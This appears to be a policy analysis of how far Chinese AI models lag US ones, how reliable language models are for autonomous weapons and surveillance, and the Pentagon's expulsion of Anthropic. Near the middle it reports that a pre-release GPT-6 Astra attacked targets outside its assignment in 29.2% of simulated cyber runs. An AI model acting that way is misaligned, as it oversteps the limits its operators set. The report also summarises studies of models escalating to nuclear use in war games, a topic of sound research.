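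The lag was longer when the models had to carry out a long attack on a simulated network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as even Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in cyber skills. So the institute's overall finding of a four-to-seven-month lag describes GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months, so open-weight models had gained ground. It warned that the results don't show how large the lag is in other skills, or whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since made.

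CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best model, level with OpenAI's GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own results had implied a lag of about two months. The choice of tests explains most of this difference. CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing any scores and included two non-public problem sets, which developers had little chance to train on. On one of these, PortBench, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two models scored almost the same on the public mathematics tests.

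CAISI is part of the government of one of the competitors, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it probably has a political agenda. The article notes that CAISI shows a widening gap between the two countries, while a private index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. But CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly, and others have found the same pattern. According to *How far behind are open models*, public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also cautions that private testers often rent open-weight models from outside hosts, and poor hosting can lower the scores and exaggerate the gap.

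CAISI and AISI both found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber work, a lag of four months, although AISI's longer attack simulations gave a lag of almost seven. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall abilities at the level of a model from December 2025, a lag of six months. Any single figure for China's lag therefore depends on the model, the skill and how the lag is measured.

CAISI's method can also be used to estimate how a lag affects the work a state can get done. It uses test results to estimate each model's ability *θ* and each task's difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on *θ* − *δ*. On CAISI's scale, each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93%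 of the time. If V4 Pro already succeeds 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 can add less than 5 percentage points. If V4 Pro succeeds once in a hundred attempts, GPT-5.5 should succeed about once in eight. An eight-month lag therefore makes almost no difference to a state's routine paperwork, but a large difference on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

The newest figures are harder to compare. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Artificial Analysis had changed its method shortly before, and some of the Chinese models' drop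 comes from the new tests. The Tom's Hardware article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs.

In cybersecurity, some Americans fear that Chinese models are close behind the best American ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and claimed that, of the models it had tested, only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cited an unnamed American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release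 only five months before the finding. The committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* nonetheless put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on its combined cyber index in October. Both findings may be right, because a model can be strong at building exploits and weaker at other parts of an attack. The two estimates are also close, at five months and six to seven months.

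Open-weight models are a worse fallback for the Pentagon than these lags suggest. The same congressional report finds that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance. If the Pentagon wouldn't put a Chinese model on a classified network, it would have to accept a weaker one. The committees were arguing for public support of an American alternative, but their description matches the government tests, in which the strongest open-weight models were Chinese.

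### How one lead closed

AISI has models attack simulated networks, including The Last Ones, which represents a company with about 20 machines. To finish it, a model must complete 32 attack steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026 the institute found that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10, while a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. A state that had lost Anthropic as a supplier in April could therefore have bought a model from OpenAI that matched the April result about a month later, but it would still have been behind because Anthropic's model had improved.

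Ten attempts per model are too few to measure how far the other model lags behind Mythos Preview. If the two models tested in May were equally good and finished nine of their 20 combined attempts, Mythos Preview would have at least this large a lead by chance almost one time in five.

Kimi K3 finished the attack once in 10 attempts in July, three months after Mythos Preview. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It was much further behind on ExploitBench, where it scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Those models gained the ability to run any code they chose on the target in an average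 of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

A weaker model can make up part of the difference by trying again, though not on a step it can't do at all. If Kimi K3 really succeeds one time in ten and each attempt is independent, nine attempts give it a 61% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the newer Mythos Preview. Repeated attempts can be cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. But The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a guarded network, the first failure might expose the attacker, and then the success rate per attempt is what matters.

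### A lead of weeks and a change of supplier that takes months

Anthropic was vetted for 18 months before receiving its facility clearance, which permits a company to handle classified information. When the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, it allowed 180 days to remove the company's products. If each lead lasted the median seven weeks, the top position on Epoch AI's index would change hands three or four times in 180 days and about 11 times in 18 months.

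A buyer this slow can't benefit from chasing the leading model, because another will probably have overtaken it before it is in use. The buyer does better to keep several suppliers approved and take each one's updates as they arrive. The harm from losing one supplier is then the usual difference in performance between that company's models and its competitors', which is small on most general tests, plus whatever work stops during the changeover. The changeover will often do more harm than the difference in performance. This weakens the claim that a company's refusal endangers the country by denying it the best model and, equally, the case for expelling a company over a limit that affects a few uses.

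Neither period measures exactly how long a switch takes, because the 180 days are a deadline and a competitor that already has a clearance can skip most of the 18 months. But the House Homeland Security Committee's report says that replacing an AI model built into other products can take months of work, even in ordinary businesses.

Slow procurement can also erase a country's lead over another. Suppose the best Chinese model is seven months behind the best American one, the average gap since 2023, and an American agency needs 18 months to put a new supplier's model to work while a Chinese agency needs nine. The American agency would be using an 18-month-old model. The Chinese agency would be using the equivalent of a 16-month-old American model, and would be slightly ahead. Updates from a supplier that is already cleared should arrive much sooner, so the danger is greatest for a state that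 has expelled its supplier and must start again with a new one.

Officials have not said how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, writes that she heard in Washington that the United States should get further ahead of China before it slows down, but nobody gave her a clear answer when she asked how far. Without a number, an official can describe any limit that sets the country back even a week as a threat to its security.

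### Where a few weeks count

Cyber operations are the main exception. A software flaw is useful to an attacker only until the owner fixes it. In June 2026, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Selected partners were using the model to find flaws by April. The timing suggests that early access increased how much defenders could repair within about two months, although other models may have contributed.

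A state whose cyber agencies had no comparable model during those months could have suffered losses that buying one later would not reverse. Its spies might have relied on security flaws that others were fixing, and its own networks might have stayed open to attackers with better tools. An agency that had to wait 180 days for a replacement would have missed the whole period.

The best model's advantage disappears once a substitute is good enough for the job, even if the substitute still trails on every index. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a short time to work out the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed a single click from the victim. Epoch AI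 still placed GLM-5.3 more than half a year behind the best closed models, but it could be enough for a state or a criminal group doing this job.

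## Whether the withheld uses work well enough to confer an advantage

In the worked example, the uses that a developer forbids were worth 2 points out of 100. That value depends on the model being able to do the forbidden work. If the model often picks the wrong target, a state that lets it fire may kill civilians, lose its own soldiers or widen a war, so the state loses nothing when the developer refuses the use. Anthropic made this kind of argument about lethal autonomous warfare. The argument is weaker for mass surveillance of Americans, because language models are well suited to much of that work.

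### Anthropic's claim about weapons

Amodei claimed that Claude is not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but the court's summary of his claim includes no error rate. Outsiders therefore have to check the claim against published experiments.

Anthropic had reasons both to understate and to overstate Claude's shortcomings. A company that sells Claude has little to gain from calling it unfit for a job, which makes the admission more credible. But military officials may also accept a technical objection more easily than a moral one. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit, acknowledges that Claude, like all AI models, can make errors and behave unpredictably. It also reports that Pentagon officials had called Claude "far and away the best" model. These statements are consistent,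 since the best model on the market may still be unfit to fire a weapon.

### Advice in simulated crises

Early war games used models that are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models lead fictional nations, and most of them escalated, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more detailed simulation, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

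At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. The table shows the percentage of its games in which each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

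Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars, both of them GPT-5.2's. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Claude won eight of its 12 games against the other two models, largely by escalating further than they would, so these rates don't show that the models played badly. Some of the prompts also told a leader that the opportunity might not come again. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial, and 21 games are too few to estimate rates precisely.

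Models were much less aggressive when they answered single questions than when they played to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and most of those were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

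Part of the difference comes from the number of chances to escalate. A game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The competitive setting probably explains much of the gap between 45% and 95%.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The researchers shuffled the answer options and used a setting that leaves some randomness in a model's output, so a more controlled system might be more consistent. Still, a commander who asked one of these models the same question twice could easily get different advice.

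Anthropic's limits did not forbid most of this. A model that advises a president on a crisis is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides. The experiments are still relevant to autonomous weapons because they show how much a model's behaviour can depend on its circumstances. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of Payne's open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, so testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem cautious.

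### Choosing targets within the law

Other experiments come closer to the forbidden use. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions in 90 simulated crises. Every model ordered strikes on civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on. These models are now old, and nobody had adapted them for military work.

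*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, including dilemmas over human shields and protected buildings. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the cases where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop complied in 31% to 38.5%. Most violations happened because a model failed to detect that a legal limit applied.

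The exact scores may be unreliable. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the three models that graded the answers, so each helped grade its own. Li and colleagues also report running the tests in January and February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. Because they chose hard cases, an 8% failure rate does not mean that 8% of ordinary strikes would be unlawful.

Models do better when a question points them to the rule. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best models got about 95% right, and even Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, got 81%. The two studies used different small models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can know most of the rules and still fail to apply them in a messy situation, where it may, for example, not recognise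 a hospital.

### What would actually fly the drone

The model that flies a drone may be much weaker than the model a developer withholds. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, so a drone that must work without that link has to carry its model on board, where space and power are limited. Li and colleagues ran the small models on a gaming laptop and found that they took 27 to 31 seconds per decision, against a target of five. Compressing the models to a quarter of their size cut the time to 17 to 20 seconds, but legal compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%.

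Large models also have trouble flying drones. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find and approach civilian targets such as a parked car. The best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded in 64.4% of simulated runs, and Claude Opus 5 in 46.2%. Claude took about three seconds to choose each action, which was often too slow to follow a moving target. The researchers then trained a small, 2-billion-parameter model for this task. Its success rate in simulation rose from zero to 31.2%, and it beat the frontier models on a real drone.

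Claude Opus 5 completed 46.7% of its missions when it controlled four drones directly and 86.7% when it directed four other models that each flew one drone. In the directing role, Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 93.3% and Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, completed 53.3%. On these missions, none of which required distinguishing soldiers from civilians, a military that lost access to Claude would therefore lose little if Google sold it Gemini, but a good deal if it had to rely on Qwen.

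Acharya, Goyette and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, used a similar division of labour for defence against drones. A language model assigned each defending robot a role, such as scouting, capturing an intruder or destroying it on contact, and conventional software steered the robot. The researchers call their simulation low-fidelity, so its results are only weak evidence of performance in combat. But the design suggests that if an officer approved each order to destroy, the system could keep much of the benefit of coordination without making the decision to kill.

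### How far "usually right" is from "safe to fire"

A model can perform well on average and still fail too often to be used in a weapon. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour, but reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

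METR's statistical model can extend those figures to higher success rates. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and a 50% rate means even odds. Since the 80% tasks were a quarter as long, the odds of success are roughly the 50% task length divided by the length of the given task. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so the AI model would reach it only on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR has since estimated that the 50% task length for an early version of Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours. If the same relation held, that version would reach 99% on tasks of about ten minutes. These results are extrapolated from software tasks and do not measure performance in weapons, but they show how much harder a 99% standard is to meet.

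Besides failing at assigned tasks, a model may do things nobody asked for. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated cyber runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since the figures count completed attacks and a weaker model may have tried and failed, but in a weapon greater skill makes an attack on the wrong target worse.

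### Human error, older weapons and progress

Soldiers also misidentify targets, and a machine that makes fewer mistakes could save lives. The fair comparison is with people who have the same information and the same few seconds to decide. Drinkall's simulations and the WARBENCH study include no such human baseline, so they cannot show that Claude would do worse than a tired young soldier. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier war game in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game tested strategy rather than target identification.

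Even if machines make errors at the same rate as soldiers, their errors may be more dangerous because the machines can all fail at once. Suppose that 1,000 soldiers and 1,000 identical drones each have a 1% chance of misreading a situation. If the soldiers err independently, about ten of them will get it wrong. If the drones all react to the same misleading sight in the same way, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that every one does. An enemy who discovers the misleading sight can produce it on purpose.

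Many autonomous weapons don't use a language model. Ships have long carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and some loitering munitions home in on radar signals by themselves. Claude's weaknesses are therefore not an argument against all autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon also loses less when Anthropic refuses to supply Claude for such weapons, because it can build many of them without Claude.

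The strongest reply to Anthropic is that models improve quickly. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of software task that models can complete 80% of the time doubles about every 4.2 months. By the same rough arithmetic, if a model completes a task half the time, its successors would need 6.6 doublings, or about 28 months, to complete it 99 times in 100, and about 42 months to complete it 999 times in 1,000. A limit justified only by such failures could lose its justification within a few years. The Astra result is a reason for caution, because greater skill did not keep the model within its instructions.

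### What Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires

A military can also test a weapon itself, and the Pentagon's rules require such testing. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

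The department must test an autonomous weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must work as expected, and if it can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt, such as those that protect ships and bases from missile barrages. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

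If the department applied these rules strictly, Anthropic's limit would make little practical difference for now, because a version of Claude that was too unreliable would fail the tests, and passing them would undercut Anthropic's stated reason for refusing. The limit matters when the company and the department interpret the evidence differently, or when the department relaxes its rules. The department can relax them without Congress because the directive is a policy, not a statute. An any-lawful-use clause would then let it keep using the model.

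Anthropic's legal argument somewhat helps the government. To show that it could not sabotage the Pentagon, the company stressed that officials put every model through "rigorous and multilayered" testing before deployment. If officials can test that well, they might reasonably claim to judge a weapon better than a supplier who never sees it used. But approving a model for analysis and office work is very different from approving it for lethal use.

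The second kind of approval takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a single failure. Those trials also have to resemble the war in which the weapon will be used, as GPT-5.2's change under deadlines suggests. A new model could need a new round of tests, and developers release models every few months. The Pentagon may therefore have to choose between a thoroughly tested model and the latest one, which would further reduce the advantage of putting a frontier model in a weapon.

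### Surveillance of Americans

According to the California court, Anthropic also raised a technical objection to surveillance, warning the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Engineers could reduce this fault with filters and human checks. Assembling a profile from purchase records, locations and social media posts mostly means reading, matching and summarising, which language models do well. An analyst can also correct a wrong match later, which is not possible with a missile strike.

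How well surveillance works depends on its purpose. Suppose that 1,000 foreign agents live among 260 million American adults, and that a system flags 99% of the agents and only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 agents and about 260,000 innocent people, so only one flagged person in 264 would be an agent. Better models would reduce the false alarms, but finding a few hidden people remains hard. Compiling a file on a known journalist or protester involves no such search. Today's models are therefore better suited to compiling these files, the use that most threatens civil liberties, than to finding hidden agents, which would help national security most.

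It is also hard to see how mass domestic surveillance would give the United States an advantage over a foreign rival. Anthropic's terms already allowed the Pentagon to analyze foreign intelligence. The limit concerned mass surveillance of Americans, which is different from investigating a particular suspect. The government gives up the chance to find spies, saboteurs or foreign influence campaigns by searching the whole population's data. That could matter, especially in a war, when one saboteur might disable a port. But knowing more about its own citizens does not give a state better missiles or more information about a rival's plans, and the police and the courts have other ways to pursue suspected agents.

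The dispute over surveillance is therefore mainly about whether existing law protects Americans well enough, and whether a supplier may step in if it doesn't. Reliability tests could not settle either question.

### Which limits should expire

A developer that withholds a use because its model is unreliable should allow that use once the model is reliable enough. It could say in advance what evidence would change its mind, such as an error rate below a set maximum in realistic trials against an adaptive enemy, with experienced soldiers doing the same task for comparison. Without such a standard, the Pentagon has good reason to suspect that the company will find a new objection once the old one no longer applies. The standard should apply to each use separately, because a model may be ready to intercept drones over the open sea long before it is ready to pick out fighters in a crowded city.

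Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare probably doesn't rest on reliability alone. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei discussed autonomous weapons alongside surveillance and called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on their fellow citizens, and a government with reliable autonomous weapons would need fewer soldiers. The risk of such orders being carried out grows as the weapons improve. If Anthropic kept its ban after Claude had passed every reasonable test, it would have to defend the ban on political grounds.

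Better models will not remove the reason for the company's ban on mass surveillance, because they strengthen the objection to such surveillance. A new law could make the ban unnecessary, either by forbidding the practice or by setting safeguards that the company accepts.

While autonomous weapons work badly, the state loses little by not having Claude in them. As they improve, the forbidden use becomes more valuable and the technical reason for forbidding it weakens. A company that defends its limit on the grounds that the weapons are unreliable will therefore face the most pressure to drop it when it has the least evidence to support it.

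## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's refusal is the closest thing to an experiment on how a state reacts when a developer keeps a limit. Several companies could sell frontier models to the Pentagon, but Anthropic kept two restrictions that its rivals were willing to drop, and the Pentagon expelled it. Anthropic also differed from its rivals in other ways. The military relied on it most, it argued its case in public, and President Trump considered it a political opponent. Any of these differences could have made the reaction harsher, or slower, than it would have been for another company.

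### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

The restrictions caused no recorded trouble for about two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude from the start, and officials gave Anthropic its Top Secret clearance with those restrictions in force. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made a two-year, up-to-$200 million agreement with the company to bring AI into work across the department. A month later the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

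The dispute began over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for using AI in unclassified work. The department wanted Claude on the platform, but only under a clause allowing any lawful use, which also covered the department's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic dates this demand to September 2025 in a court petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its two bans.

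Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, has since described much wider limits. He told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have been describing older terms, because Anthropic offered its concessions in a new contract that the two sides never signed. In the California case, nobody disputed that only two restrictions still divided them when the talks failed.

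From 4 December 2025, Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract wording, and Judge Lin found the tone respectful throughout. On 9 January Hegseth ordered his department to put an any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services. This made the department's negotiating position a general rule and left Michael less room to make an exception. Meanwhile, Hegseth said publicly that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons in an interview with the New York Times.

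On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

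Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Pentagon that needed time to change over. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

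Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access to them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, issued stop-work orders to the company.

The negotiations continued anyway. On 2 March Michael wrote the memo that called Anthropic an "unacceptable" threat to national security, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation. On the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei a message that appears to have had new contract wording attached. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove the company's products from every system within 180 days.

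Michael's email suggests that by then the two sides differed more over wording than over whether Claude should stay, though it doesn't show which side had changed its position. Government lawyers argued that officials would hardly have kept negotiating if they had wanted to punish the company for its public statements. Judge Lin read the email the opposite way, finding it plausible that officials would have made a quiet deal with Anthropic once they had punished it in public.

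### Seven months to remove a model

Michael later admitted that the Pentagon had relied on a single model. Analysts use Maven, Palantir's intelligence platform, to look through satellite images and drone footage. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of BBC reporting, Maven passed data to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers.

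The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, one day after the ban, and the Pentagon kept using Claude in that war even though Hegseth had just called Anthropic a risk to national security. Anthropic's two limits were in force during both operations, and there is no sign that they prevented either.

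Officials reported progress on the removal as percentages rather than dollars. Fortune (2026) reported the first figure, from a Pentagon post in June. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports the second, which Michael gave to reporters in September. MyJoyOnline's copy of the BBC's report, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, includes the announcement that the Pentagon had finished. The table lists these dates beside the deadlines.

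| Date in 2026 | Days since the ban | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | 108 | The Pentagon says it has moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows |
| 27 August | 181 | Hegseth's six months run out |
| 1 September | 186 | The 180 days in the March order run out |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael says that about 90% has moved |
| 30 September | 215 | Michael's target for finishing |
| 5 October | 220 | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

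The department moved its work at an average of about 0.6 percentage points a day up to mid-June, and at less than half that rate over the next 12 weeks. The two figures may not be comparable, because the June post referred to AI workflows in general and Michael was discussing classified systems. But a slowdown would be expected if staff moved the easy jobs first. In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

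Accounts differ on Maven, probably the hardest system to change. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago". In early October, people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude had been in use until the previous week for research, for intelligence gathering and in operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had switched Maven's main functions while some units still ran Claude elsewhere. Michael had reason to make the change look easy. The BBC's sources included former officials, who may have been describing arrangements that had already ended.

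The Pentagon did not announce that it had stopped using Claude until the BBC asked about it. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the department used Claude at all, he gave a narrower answer than the October statement. He said the department did not use it for "war activities", for its supply chain, or for the things that Anthropic refused to do.

Mythos seems to have had an unofficial exemption. A source told the BBC that Pentagon employees used it during the dispute. In May, Michael had called it "a separate national security moment".

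Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play". Seven months is a long time to switch software, though short for a military programme, and the Pentagon was fighting a war at the time. It also had willing suppliers with models of similar quality. A state without such suppliers would probably have needed longer.

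Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members also had to make changes, rebuilding some products to keep their Pentagon contracts. They described ended contracts, frozen partnerships and "workflows thrown into disarray", but they were arguing against the ban and gave no total cost. Contractors that still rely on Claude for federal work continue to face legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

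### A supplier that stayed through a war

The Iran war provided some evidence against the fear of hold-up. Claude kept running after the ban, and none of the reports describes an attempt by Anthropic to interrupt it.

This is weaker evidence of goodwill than it looks. Anthropic could not shut down the copies on Pentagon systems, and Trump had threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out. It was also suing the government over an accusation that it was untrustworthy, which gave it good reason to behave well. Anthropic's decision to give the government access to Mythos after the ban is better evidence.

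The phase-out also let the Pentagon keep using Claude until the replacements were ready. This avoided most of any gap like the one that did the most harm in the worked example, where units went two months without a working model. But the case can't show what would have happened if Claude had become unavailable on 28 February. It also doesn't resolve AFPI's complaint about "operational uncertainty", because one supplier's conduct in one war, under threat of prosecution, doesn't show how the next supplier would behave.

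### Whether the replacements are worse

Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven users who had seen the newer versions of ChatGPT liked them much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He was defending his own decision, and he cited no survey or test. Users may also have been comparing new models with an old version of Claude, because a department removing Claude had little reason to install Anthropic's latest versions.

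Other evidence suggests that Claude was hard to replace. A former senior defence official told the BBC that there was "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" when Hegseth first gave the order. People who knew how the department worked called Claude a critical tool for sorting through large quantities of information. None of them claimed that the replacements had since failed, and two of the BBC's sources said parts of the military had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months.

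A serving official told Vincent that, using Claude on a home computer, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The model itself may account for little of this twelvefold difference, since the gap between two leading models on most general tests is far smaller. The official complained that GenAI.mil has no interface for connecting other software, can't reach the user's inbox, and doesn't let users build agents (AI programs that carry out several steps by themselves). Putting Claude on the same platform would have fixed none of these problems, so the official's experience fits the adoption theories.

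The upheaval did leave the Pentagon with several AI suppliers instead of one. Michael called its earlier reliance on a single model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any supplier might fall behind. Part of the work of switching therefore went into backups that the department needed anyway, although it could have added OpenAI, Google and xAI without removing Claude.

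Michael praised the new models for their speed and general quality. He did not say whether the Pentagon had used them for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. If it has not, the government went to considerable trouble to win a freedom it did not immediately use. The effort would still have served a purpose for the Pentagon, which objected to the principle of a supplier setting conditions.

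### Anthropic's losses and its growth

In court, Anthropic forecast that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with fear or confusion about being associated with it. Investors raised similar worries. The partner that switched models for its Food and Drug Administration contract had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year.

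These figures come from the company's own executives, in a lawsuit where evidence of serious harm helped its case. They also describe possible losses more than actual ones, because an inquiry may not lead to a cancellation. That partner is the only departing customer the court described in any detail.

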